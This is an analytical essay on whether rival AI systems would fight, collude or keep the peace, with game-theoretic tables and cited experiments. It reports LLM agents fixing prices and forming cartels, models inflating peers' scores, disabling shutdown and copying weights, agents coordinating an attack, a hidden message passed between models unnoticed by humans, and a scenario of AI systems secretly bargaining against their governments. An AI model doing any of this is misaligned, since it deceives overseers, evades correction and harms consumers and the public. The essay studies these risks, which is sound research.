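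Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he announced a more specific agreement that neither side would launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

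A rival would find that promise hard to check. An inspector might confirm that an officer had to press a button, but not that the officer had time to question the AI system's advice. The incident channel requires less trust. For example, if an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese hospitals, the US government could use the channel to explain this before China mistook the attack for an act of war, though China would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

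Neither agreement limits training, compute or the size of a lead, and the two governments are still competing over all three. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump said at the regional summit there that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Barnett still recommends that the two countries share information about data centres and AI capabilities, because this could build enough trust for a later treaty. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail.

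### A treaty that unites AI systems against both states

A treaty could end the rivalry between two states and leave both powerless. This happens in one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. The United States and China each come to depend on a misaligned superintelligence, and an arms race brings them close to war. They use their AI systems to negotiate a peace. Human experts first suggest replacing existing chips with ones that cannot run anything the treaty forbids. The AI systems offer to also design a joint successor themselves, Consensus-1, to enforce the treaty.

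Both states accept and retire their old systems. But Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between the two old systems' own aims, and it later kills almost everyone. By carrying out a treaty that was supposed to protect them, the governments helped the two systems complete the kind of merger that Dai described.

For this to happen, several things have to go wrong:

1. Both states' leading AI systems are misaligned, and neither state finds out in time.
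2. Both governments let these systems shape the treaty, perhaps because its technical terms are too complicated for people.
3. The systems reach a private bargain that neither reveals to its own government.
4. They can build a successor that pursues the bargain, and each can check that the other hasn't cheated.
5. Human inspectors can't tell what the successor really wants.
6. Both states put it in charge of their data centres and weapons, and lose the ability to remove it.

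If each step had a 70% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole sequence would have about a 12% chance. These figures are only illustrative, and the steps may be correlated. For example, systems capable enough to build a joint successor might also be capable enough to hide its purpose. The scenario also assumes that the systems have solved the alignment problem well enough to give the successor the aims they chose.

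Governments could interrupt this sequence at several points. Human negotiators could insist on terms they understand, and each state could build its own monitoring devices with simple, well-tested software. If one system were aligned, it could reveal the other's secret offer, though its government would have to believe the warning. The most direct safeguard is to refuse to build a joint successor and keep the two AI systems separate, but each state would still have a system that could fight the other's, the danger that led them to negotiate.

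## Can AI systems be trained or paid to compete or to keep the peace?

Whether two separate AI systems fight or collude depends partly on how developers have trained them and on what each stands to gain. Most of the evidence about how present systems treat each other comes from simulated markets.

### Fixing prices without talking

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer instructed two GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit while setting prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents saw both prices after every round but couldn't communicate, and nobody told them that the competitor was a computer. Across 42 runs, the agents consistently arrived at prices above the competitive level.

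Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. When the instructions included a reminder that the cheaper firm usually sells more, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. Without the reminder, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. The results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

The agents wrote plans for their next moves, and some of these plans warned against starting a price war. To test whether such warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so customers paid more partly because the agents were trying to avoid price wars.

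Real competitors may use different models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four firms using cheap models from four developers. When the same model ran all four firms, Claude captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none, because its prices drifted so high that customers left.

Mixing the models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than one would expect from the other models in them, because Gemini opened with high prices and the others followed. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. But two GPT firms were enough to keep any market from settling down, so the least steady member may limit how stable an arrangement between AI systems can be.

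Telling the systems to behave well may not be enough either. Lee cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prompt forbidding collusion did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the start-up Andon Labs, AI agents run competing vending machines at the same location. According to TechFeed, the agents can email each other, trade and transfer money, and they know their competitors are AI systems but not which models.

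Some AI systems form cartels. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised one that raised the price of bottled water to $3. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did. Claude Fable 5 reversed that decline. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes it as the only model to initiate price-fixing in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and says it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

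These agreements don't always last. In a July 2026 contest, all the agents were buying drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026), the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take its competitors' customers. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, though one trick can't explain a whole year's earnings. This is an example of the commitment problem, since nothing in the simulation forced Sol to keep its word.

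Training a model out of such behaviour may make it less profitable. Andon Labs found Opus 4.8 better aligned than its predecessors but worse at making money in the simulation. A developer whose customers want profitable agents has a reason to accept some collusion.

### Protecting each other from shutdown

AI systems sometimes side with each other even when nobody has given them a reason to. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments by researchers at two Californian universities. They asked each of seven models to evaluate another AI system or manage its files, when doing the job honestly would lead to that system's shutdown. All seven sometimes protected the other system. Some inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server.

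Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials where it had a history of good relations with the other system. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly and refuse the task. The models also protected systems that had been uncooperative towards them, though less often. The seven models came from six developers, so the tendency isn't specific to one company's training.

It is unclear whether this is solidarity. The models may have been playing a role familiar from fiction, or overextending a lesson about avoiding harm. The researchers had not yet tested whether models would do the same to keep a human employee from being fired. If models did, reluctance to cause harm would explain the results better than loyalty between AI systems.

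METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its finding that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

These experiments don't show how systems with far greater abilities would behave. The pricing agents colluded to pursue a goal that people had given them, and the profits went to imaginary owners. No system in these experiments could verify another's aims, hand its resources to a joint successor or gain lasting power for itself. More capable systems might form lasting alliances, or they might find more ways to profit from betrayal, as Sol did. They might also behave differently when they recognise that they are in an experiment. But models from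 different developers, and successive models from one developer, behaved very differently in the same markets, which suggests that training choices matter.

### Aims with a limited appetite

Developers could try to build AI systems that need only modest resources. A calculation with the earlier attack rule shows that such a system would gain little from conquest.

Suppose a system holds 50 of 100 units of land. If it attacks and wins, it has 90 units, because the fighting destroys 10. If it loses, it has none. It should therefore attack if its chance of winning is greater than the value of 50 units divided by the value of 90.

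| How the system values land | It attacks if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally | 56% |
| Value grows with the square root of the amount | 75% |
| Nothing beyond the first 40 units matters | It never attacks |

The last system already has everything it can use, but a limited appetite prevents war only if the system has enough and expects to keep it. If it held only 10 units, it would attack whenever its chance of winning was above 25%. It might also attack out of fear. If it held 50 units but saw a one-in-five chance that its rival would take them all, restraint would give it only an 80% chance of keeping what it needs, so it would attack if its chance of winning was higher than that.

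People would also be safer with AI systems whose wants can be satisfied. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models a system that gives some weight to human welfare and the rest to its own aims. In a simplified version, people have lost all leverage over the system, and one more unit of resources would add 1 to human welfare or 9 to the system's own aims. The system leaves the unit to people only if their welfare has more than 90% of the weight. If greater capability raises the 9 to 99, the weight must exceed 99%. Mohseni concludes that insatiable systems need almost perfect alignment as they become more capable. A system with no further use for the unit would leave it to people even if it gave their welfare very little weight.

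Nobody knows how to reliably train an AI system to want only a limited amount of resources. A system that wants only 40 units may also want to be certain of having them, and could use any amount of resources to guard them. Mohseni finds that if AI variants that keep more resources spread faster, alignment lasts only while something reliably punishes the misaligned ones. The same competition would also favour variants that want more.

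### Drawing threats towards something harmless

Systems that don't want conquest may still face threats from those that do. An aligned system is vulnerable because a rival can threaten the people it cares about. A surrogate goal is an extra aim, given to a system in advance, that redirects such threats towards something harmless.

Suppose system A looks after a hospital worth 10 units to the people it serves. Its developer trains it to treat the loss of a worthless digital sculpture as seriously as the loss of the hospital. System B then demands 4 units and threatens to destroy either the hospital or the sculpture. B would lose 1 unit by carrying out either threat.

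| What happens | B threatens the hospital | B threatens the sculpture |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | People lose 4, B gains 4 | People lose 4, B gains 4 |
| A refuses and B carries out the threat | People lose 10, B loses 1 | People lose nothing, B loses 1 |

If A pays 70% of the time, people lose an average of 5.8 units when B threatens the hospital but only 2.8 when it threatens the sculpture. B gains an average of 2.5 units either way, so it has no reason to resist the change. The developer could give B a reason to switch targets by making the sculpture slightly cheaper to destroy.

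This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one side better off and neither worse off. This one is safe because the developer doesn't need to know how often A would give in. As long as A responds to both threats in the same way, the people it serves do at least as well as before, whether or not it gives in.

That condition is hard to meet. If A took threats to the sculpture less seriously than threats to the hospital, B would go back to threatening the hospital. If A cared about the sculpture too much, it might waste resources defending it. B must also be able to tell that A really has the extra aim. Current training methods are probably too imprecise to give A exactly this aim, although a rough version might still divert some threats.

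The same idea could make war less destructive. In the earlier land dispute, A could expect 50 units from war and B 30. If they let a simulation decide the winner instead, they would avoid the losses of fighting, so A could expect 60 and B 40. But the loser would still have its real weapons. If B lost the simulation, it would get nothing by accepting the result but could expect 30 units from a real war, so both sides would have to bind themselves to the result beforehand.

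### The race to commit first

Systems that can make binding commitments can also commit to unreasonable demands. In the same dispute, both sides would rather accept any split that gives A between 50 and 70 of the 100 units than go to war. If A first commits irrevocably to rejecting anything below 69, B does best by accepting 31. If B first commits to rejecting anything below 49, A does best by accepting 51. Each side therefore wants to commit first. If both make these commitments at once, their demands total 118 units and they must fight, although both would have preferred a more even split.

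This is called a commitment race. It could be worse between AI systems than between states, because a system might be able to commit within seconds by changing its own code. The pressure to be first would push it to commit before it had learned much about its rival. It might even avoid finding out what its rival had done, since the rival gains nothing by committing to a demand that the system never hears.

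Developers could train systems to wait and to commit only to fair procedures. But a rival could exploit a system that always waits and then gives in. To prevent this, the system could reject unfair demands often enough that a rival gains nothing by making them. Suppose a fair split would give rival A 60 units, but A demands 69 from system B. If B rejects the demand, they fight, and A can expect only 50. B would have to reject such demands a little more than 47% of the time to make the fair split better for A. B loses very little by refusing, since it can expect 30 units from war and would get 31 by giving in.

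This policy would still lead to some wars, especially if the two sides disagreed about what was fair. Surrogate goals or simulated wars could limit the damage. Developers would have to choose the policy before the systems met, because a system already in a race has little time to reconsider.

### What training text teaches

The text that language models learn from includes stories and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves. They trained small models from scratch, varying only what the training text said about AI. Then they gave each model questions that described a situation and offered an aligned action and a misaligned one.

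| What the training text said about AI | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text from the web | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the training text. The good examples also reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. The bad examples made no difference on those questions. Most of the benefit remained after further training to make the models helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

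A developer might use the same method to influence how AI systems treat each other. It could add training documents in which AI systems refuse to join a plot, or settle a dispute without harming anyone outside it. This would take little computing power, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last tenth of the initial training.

But choosing between two written answers is very different from dealing with another system over weeks. Tice and colleagues didn't test encounters between AI systems, and their models were far smaller than today's best. A misaligned system might also learn from such documents what people hope to see. The study is good evidence that training text influences a model's stated choices, but weaker evidence that it could prevent a war or a conspiracy.

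### Rights and contracts

People could also give AI systems something to lose. Salib and Goldstein propose giving them legal rights to hold property and make contracts. In their basic game, people and an AI system each get 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. A lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

Trade can change this by making peace more valuable. Suppose it adds 2,500 to each side's payoff if both hold back. Peace is then worth 5,500 to each side, more than a successful attack. But each side still does better by attacking if it expects an attack. With these figures, the AI system holds back only if it thinks the chance that people will hold back is above two thirds.

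This works only while AI systems need something from people. Suppose people need 30% of all resources to be as well off as before AI, and that this share is also enough to keep them working. In Mohseni's model, a system that gives them this share keeps the other 70% at full productivity. It would do better without people if it could produce more than 70% as much on its own. Once it doesn't need them at all, giving them the 30% makes sense only if they could otherwise destroy more than 30% of what it can produce. Salib and Goldstein accept a limit of this kind, and Mohseni quotes them as saying that the most capable systems "may simply not need anything from humans".

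If AI systems had the right to own property and sue each other, they would have less need to arm themselves, and several powers might coexist for as long as courts could enforce their rulings. But these rights would also let misaligned systems grow rich legally and make contracts with each other. Courts could refuse to enforce contracts that harm outsiders, but only if they understood them.

### Why would an AI system believe the offer?

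A developer can retrain a system, delete it or erase its memory of a promise. Developers also routinely invent situations to test their systems, so a system might reasonably suspect that a genuine offer is another test, and each fictional offer gives it more reason to.

A developer could make its offers more credible by keeping small promises first and letting later systems see the record. It could place rewards in a trust whose managers have a legal duty to pay. It could also reserve one verifiable kind of message for genuine offers and never use it in tests.

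Anthropic has made one promise of this sort. According to Kahn, it tells Claude, in the document that guides Claude's training, that it will try to preserve the weights of retired models even if the company closes. Storing the weights costs little and gives a system one less reason to resist being replaced. But a company can rewrite such a document, as Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause development.

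Larger bargains are harder because the balance of power may shift after the two sides agree. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that a war with AI systems could also be harder to limit. Human enemies can often limit a war by respecting obvious boundaries, such as borders or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no territory, cities or civilians, so neither side might have an obvious place to stop. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems territory of their own or a role in democratic institutions. Either would give them a stake in peace, but it would also give misaligned systems a base that people could not easily take back.

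### Paying one system to expose another

People could also make an AI system a narrower offer, a reward for revealing another system's misconduct. This could break up an alliance of AI systems against people, because each member would risk being reported by another first.

The conspirators can make offers too. Suppose system B plans to seize 1,000 units of resources and promises system A half of them for keeping quiet. People offer A 60 units for reporting the plan, and A thinks there is a 90% chance they will keep their promise. The table compares an insatiable A, which values every unit equally, with one that has no use for more than 40 units.

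| Offer | Value to an insatiable A | Value to an A that needs only 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| People pay 60 units, with a 90% chance of keeping their word | 54 | 36 |
| B's plan has a 20% chance of success, and B a 50% chance of sharing | 50 | 4 |
| B's plan has a 40% chance of success, and B a 50% chance of sharing | 100 | 8 |
| B's plan has a 90% chance of success, and B a 90% chance of sharing | 405 | 32 |

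People narrowly outbid B for the insatiable system's help when the plan is likely to fail. When the plan is likely to succeed, they would have to offer 450 units, nearly half of everything, to outbid B. Rewards are therefore most useful early, before any conspiracy has a good chance of succeeding. The system with a limited appetite reports B in every case, because it prefers a likely small payment to a less likely large one. But B could also bribe this system with only 40 units if it could offer them immediately and with certainty.

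The comparison leaves out retaliation. A might fear that B would succeed despite the report and then punish it, so people would also have to protect informants. And if the two systems shared an aim, A might help B without payment.

Rewards can also encourage false reports. If the reward were 60 units and inspectors mistakenly confirmed 5% of false reports, each false report would earn 3 units on average. A penalty of more than about 3.2 units for each report inspectors rejected would remove the incentive, but it might also discourage honest reports that are hard to prove. A system might also provoke another into misconduct to collect the reward.

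### Peace and collusion require the same skills

The skills that help AI systems avoid war also help them collude against people. Fish and colleagues' experiment is a small example. The two firms avoided undercutting each other because of worry about price wars, so customers paid higher prices.

Suppose, using invented figures, that training systems to negotiate lowers the chance of a war between them from 30% to 10% but raises the chance of successful collusion against people from 10% to 20%. The training is worthwhile if the two disasters are equally bad, makes no difference overall if collusion is twice as bad as war, and does more harm than good if collusion is worse than that. Even a developer that trains only for peace has to compare these risks.

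Some measures avoid part of this dilemma. A surrogate goal makes a failed negotiation less harmful without making the systems better at reaching agreements. A limited appetite reduces what a system would gain from attacking either its rivals or people. Simulated wars don't avoid the dilemma, because systems that can bind themselves to accept the result can probably bind themselves to a conspiracy too.

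People could also try to control which agreements AI systems make, by requiring them to negotiate through channels that human inspectors can read and training them to reject deals that harm anyone outside the negotiation. Outside enforcement worked better than a prohibition in the experiment that Lee cites, but enforcement depends on inspectors who can recognise a harmful deal. Agents in Fish and colleagues' markets raised prices without exchanging messages, so inspectors would have had no agreement to read.

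The right balance may also change over time. While people can still switch AI systems off, a fight between those systems can do only limited damage, and rewards for exposing collusion seem more valuable than skill at making peace. Peacemaking could become more valuable once the systems are strong enough for their wars to kill large numbers of people. But developers may not notice when this happens, and systems that have learned to distrust each other may be hard to retrain.

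## Is it wise to pursue a world of many rival AI systems on purpose?

A developer that trains AI systems to distrust each other is betting that people are safer among rivals than under a single AI power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively accept that bet, mainly because of a short calculation.

### The 10% argument

Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the survivor is aligned. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so people will almost certainly have some advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people have a better chance if many survive.

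The argument also works with fewer systems. If ten systems each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that all ten are misaligned is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of at least one ally. With twenty systems, that chance is 88%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the 10% only as an illustration, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real figure.

People are safer among many systems only if several other things are true:

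1. Somebody will build power-seeking AGIs anyway, so the only choice is between one and several.
2. The systems' chances of being aligned are at least partly independent.
3. The aligned systems have enough power to protect people, alone or in a coalition.
4. The misaligned systems don't unite against people.
5. The rivals rarely fight long wars that people would not survive.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume the first of these, so their argument is a better guide to what people should hope for once such systems exist than to what they should do beforehand. They also concede that if lasting conflict is likely enough, people might be safer taking a one-time risk on a single system.

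### Ten systems may not be ten chances

If the ten systems are certain to be either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance of an ally falls back to 10%. Most cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one common factor, such as a flaw in the standard training method, determines whether all ten are aligned, and that otherwise their chances are independent. The chance of at least one ally is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 65%, or about 38%. If the common factor is 80% likely to determine the outcome, the chance is about 21%.

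Today's models already share many errors and perhaps some values, so the lower figures deserve some weight. A government that wanted the full 65% would have to fund systems whose developers align them in different ways, because ten companies using the same alignment method would add very little.

### How many allies do people need?

One aligned system among ten equals would have only a tenth of the power. The table shows how people's chances depend on how many aligned systems they need, again assuming that each system's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'.

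| What people need in order to survive | Each system has a 10% chance of being aligned | Each system has a 90% chance of being aligned |
|---|---|---|
| A single power that is aligned | 10% | 90% |
| At least one aligned system out of ten | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three out of ten | 7% | Over 99.9% |
| More than half of ten | Under 0.1% | 99.8% |
| All ten | Under 0.1% | 35% |

If people need three allies, they would have better odds with a single system. Adding more systems doesn't help if a certain share of them must be aligned. With 100 systems, for example, the chance that at least 20 are aligned is only about 0.2%. A large population almost certainly includes some aligned systems, but they are almost certainly a minority.

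The right-hand column shows the opposite danger. When each system has a 90% chance of being aligned, a single power is misaligned 10% of the time, but a group of ten includes at least one misaligned system 65% of the time. If one misaligned system is enough to destroy everyone, having ten systems makes disaster far more likely.

Which row applies depends largely on whether attack or defence is easier. If defence is easier, aligned systems might restrain a dangerous one, much as police limit crime without eliminating it. If attack is much easier, a single misaligned system might be enough to cause disaster. The case for rivalry is therefore strongest when alignment is unlikely but a small aligned minority can still protect people.

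Rivalry also has to last to be useful. If ten equally strong systems fight until only one remains, the survivor has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as if there had been one system from the start. The chance would be lower if aligned systems fought at a disadvantage, for example because they spent resources protecting people.

But an aligned system might help people without winning a war. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's pessimistic forecasts, suggests that aligned systems could speed up alignment research, convincingly demonstrate the danger of misaligned AI, and use up opportunities for growth that a misaligned system might otherwise exploit. This would have to happen early because, according to the same post, people would have very little chance of keeping control once incredibly powerful misaligned systems are running.

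Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people might also have some influence when most systems are misaligned, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. But small states usually have something to offer their partners, such as a harbour or a vote. People would likewise need to offer something that AI powers couldn't easily make or take.

### Checks and balances

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* makes the case for many AI systems by comparing them to political institutions. It argues that James Madison and the other designers of the American constitution faced a kind of alignment problem, because large institutions could do things no individual could, and their aims might not match the public's. The designers gave several institutions limited powers and set them against each other, rather than trying to build one institution with the right aims. They accepted slower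 government in order to avoid tyranny.

On this view, AI systems with different goals could restrain each other in the same way. If each is a small player among many, it has an interest in preserving the rules that let it trade with the others. Foresight Institute wants to preserve several powers until more capable intelligences can improve on the system, but it doesn't claim that this arrangement would be the best possible.

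*Welcome New Players* also quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who expects large numbers of AI systems to stop the occasional bad one. That prospect is much less reassuring if nine out of ten systems are misaligned than if most are aligned.

The comparison with a constitution has another weakness. A government's branches all depend on citizens for votes, taxes and soldiers, while AI powers might eventually depend only on each other. Institutions that balance each other well can still fail people who have no say in them, as the American constitution did by protecting slavery for more than seventy years. AI systems could likewise treat each other fairly under rules that gave humans no rights.

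The argument is also weaker when there are only a few AI powers. A system that controls a thousandth of the world's resources can't do much without the others, but one that controls a quarter might do better by breaking the rules.

### The fear of a single ruler

A single AI power could be dangerous even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes seriously the risks that AI kills everyone and that it creates a totalitarian world government. In an interview quoted in *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, he warns that people who try to prevent extinction by giving one organisation all the power may create a totalitarian government that no one can escape.

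Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, reports that Buterin rejects both reckless acceleration and proposals to halt AI development and move towards a world government. Buterin instead prefers technologies that help keep the world democratic and power dispersed. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports his concern that unscrupulous politicians could gain control of centralised AI.

*Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* argues that solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger of centralized power. The people in charge of an AGI would probably prefer that it follow their instructions rather than serve everybody, partly because that kind of AGI seems easier and safer to build. People who most want power also tend to get it. Because an AGI could keep a dictator in office indefinitely, a single failure of democracy could lead to permanent dictatorship, even if a democracy controlled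 the AGI at first.

This affects the 10% argument too, because a system can be aligned with its owner and still leave everyone else powerless. If half of all aligned single powers served a dictator, the chance that a single power would leave people in general in control would fall from 10% to 5%. Several AI powers might serve several dictators, but those dictators could at least obstruct each other.

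*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists other dangers of centralisation. One authority could permanently impose values that much of humanity rejects. The chance to control it would attract ruthless people, and one accident or successful attack could affect everyone. A single authority would probably also have fewer independent testers, and so be more likely to miss signs that its AI systems were deceiving people.

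Trying to create a single power might itself start a war. Foresight Institute points out that a state that believes a rival will soon be able to take over the world has a reason to attack it, even if the belief is false. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* likewise predicts that states would see a developer's bid for overwhelming power as a threat to their existence. It argues that Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how forcefully and competently governments would react.

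People who fear tyranny don't necessarily support rival AI systems. *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* still considers it least hopeless to put an obedient AGI under a sufficiently trustworthy authority, such as an international consortium that chooses its leaders for good character as well as intelligence and knowledge. The authority would need to stay trustworthy only until people had worked out how to build an AI system that serves everyone. But a consortium's members can lie about their intentions, and it might not recover from even one serious mistake.

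### A second chance

Advocates of several powers can reply to most objections by arguing that nobody else would be strong enough to correct a single misaligned or tyrannical power. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, notes that if one AI system gains a decisive advantage, people must align it perfectly on the first attempt. If many systems have similar strength, people might survive a failure and use what they learn from it to build a better system.

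Another attempt can be very valuable. As an invented example, suppose people have a 10% chance of aligning the first generation of AGIs, and experience raises this to 30% for the second generation and 50% for the third.

| Chance of surviving each failed generation | Chance of eventually aligning one of the three |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 70% | 44% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 0% | 10% |

Even a modest chance of surviving a failure is therefore better than none. But people learn from a failure only if they notice it, and a misaligned system might hide its aims for years. It might also sabotage its replacement, so the second attempt could be harder than the first.

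Millidge thinks several AI powers are more likely than one, even if no one pursues that outcome. Each increase in intelligence may require more effort than the last, hardware takes time to build, and the leading developers are close in capability. If he is right, governments don't need to create rivals on purpose and would do more good by making an existing rivalry less dangerous.

### What rivalry could cost people

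Misaligned systems may lose less by dividing the world between them than by fighting over it. Apparent rivalry would then protect people poorly, because the systems could cooperate without people noticing. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had damaging inside information about Microsoft. The researchers told it not to disclose the information but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked whether to invest in Microsoft, it replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon. Human observers couldn't interpret the remark, but another AI system did. The researchers had arranged the situation, and secretly passing on one piece of financial news is far easier than planning a conspiracy.

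If the systems remain rivals, the danger of war returns every year. If there is a 1% chance each year of an AI war that kills everyone, people's chance of surviving falls below 10% after about 230 years, and after that they would have been safer gambling once on a single power. If the annual risk is 5%, this takes about 45 years. Rivalry can still be worthwhile if it lasts just long enough for people to find something safer.

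In one proposal, governments, companies and rich individuals would own around 100 obedient AGIs. No AGI would have more than a fifth of the total power, and the others would stop any that threatened everyone. Critics doubt that this balance could last more than a few years. They expect new weapons to favour attackers, and worry that someone could disguise the source of an attack to make two rivals fight each other. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, has involved only a few states, each with cities that a counterattack could destroy.

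Adding rivals could also make each system less likely to be aligned, since in most models of AI races, developers take more risks when there are more of them. If the ten developers hurried so much that each one's chance of building an aligned system fell from 10% to 3%, the chance of getting at least one aligned system would fall from 65% to 26%.

People could lose control without a war or a conspiracy. According to Clark, Buterin argues that where there is any competition, civilisations in which people "take a back seat" will outperform those in which people insist on control. ForkLog reports that he also considers a superintelligence that obeys its human creators an "incredibly unstable balance". His concerns therefore count against both outcomes, since a single power could become a tyranny and competition between several could push people aside.

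Suppose aligned and misaligned systems start with equal resources. Misaligned systems reinvest everything and double their resources each year. Aligned systems spend some of theirs on people, so their resources grow by only 90% a year. After ten years the aligned systems hold 37% of the total, and after fifty years only 7%. They keep getting richer, but they lose influence over what happens.

Outside punishment could prevent this. In the example, a penalty that lowered the misaligned systems' growth from 100% to 90% would keep the shares equal. But somebody has to identify the misaligned systems and be strong enough to punish them. A single world authority might do this, but advocates of rivalry don't want one. Aligned powers could do it together, as long as they acted before their share became too small.

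Even a peaceful bargain might leave people much worse off. Mohseni points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, which can be far less than it had before the two sides met. Suppose people have 100 units of resources before AI and would keep only 20 after a conflict with AI systems. They would rather accept 30 than fight, even though that means losing 70% of what they had.

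Several AI powers might offer people better terms by bidding against each other for something people own or do. If people have nothing the systems need, the number of bidders makes no difference. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who is hopeful about human jobs but accepts that if people can always use extra energy to make more computing power, it could make economic sense to starve humans to run more AI.

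### When does rivalry beat the gamble?

The chance of collusion can be included in the comparison with a single power. Suppose a single power has a 10% chance of being aligned, and people survive only if it is. If there are several powers instead, they collude with probability 0.7, and people never survive collusion. In the other 30% of cases the powers remain rivals, and people survive with probability *r*. Rivalry is then the better choice if:

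**0.3 × *r* > 0.1**

Pursuing a world of rival AI systems would be wise only if people survived more than a third of rivalries. In general, the share they survive, *r*, must be greater than the chance that a single power is aligned divided by the chance that several powers don't collude. All the figures below are illustrative.

| Chance that several powers collude | Survival rate needed if a single power is 10% likely to be aligned | Survival rate needed if a single power is 30% likely to be aligned |
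|---|---|---|
| 0% | More than 10% | More than 30% |
| 50% | More than 20% | More than 60% |
| 70% | More than 33% | None is enough |
| 90% | None is enough | None is enough |

The case for rivalry depends on how people expect the rivals to behave. Someone who thinks collusion is unlikely can favour rivalry even if most wars between AI systems would kill everyone. Someone who thinks collusion is 90% likely should either prefer a single system with a 10% chance of being aligned or be indifferent between that and rivalry.

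The calculation could overstate the danger of rivalry, because some collusion falls well short of killing everyone. It could also underestimate the danger, because it assumes the same underlying chance of alignment for several powers as for one, even though a race to build them might make every system less safe.

### Rivalry as a policy

Governments can still try to align AI systems, or restrain their development until somebody knows how to align them, so they don't yet have to choose between one uncontrolled superintelligence and several. Deliberately creating rival systems would help mostly if those efforts failed, and could make that failure more likely.

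Suppose alignment or restraint would otherwise succeed half the time, and a policy of rivalry would save people in 5% of the remaining cases. Its benefit is 5% of 50%, or 2.5 percentage points. Now suppose the policy also lowers the chance of success by *d* points. The total chance of survival is:

**(50 − *d*) + 0.05 × (50 + *d*)**

This equals the original 50% when *d* is about 2.6. If extra competition did more harm than that, people would have been safer without the policy.

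| Chance that alignment or restraint would succeed | Loss that cancels the benefit if rivalry saves 5% of failures | Loss that cancels the benefit if rivalry saves 20% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 2.6 points | 12.5 points |
| 10% | 4.7 points | No possible loss is large enough |

These inputs are also invented, but the comparison is useful because a policy that made the race even slightly more reckless could cancel a rivalry benefit of a few percentage points. In Gan's race model, for example, adding a third lab raised the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%.

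Pursuing many rival AI systems makes most sense to someone who thinks alignment and restraint will almost certainly fail but that people would often survive among misaligned rivals. Many pessimists about alignment don't believe the second part, because they expect capable systems to cooperate against people. Optimists about alignment have less reason to want a fallback and more to lose from a faster race.

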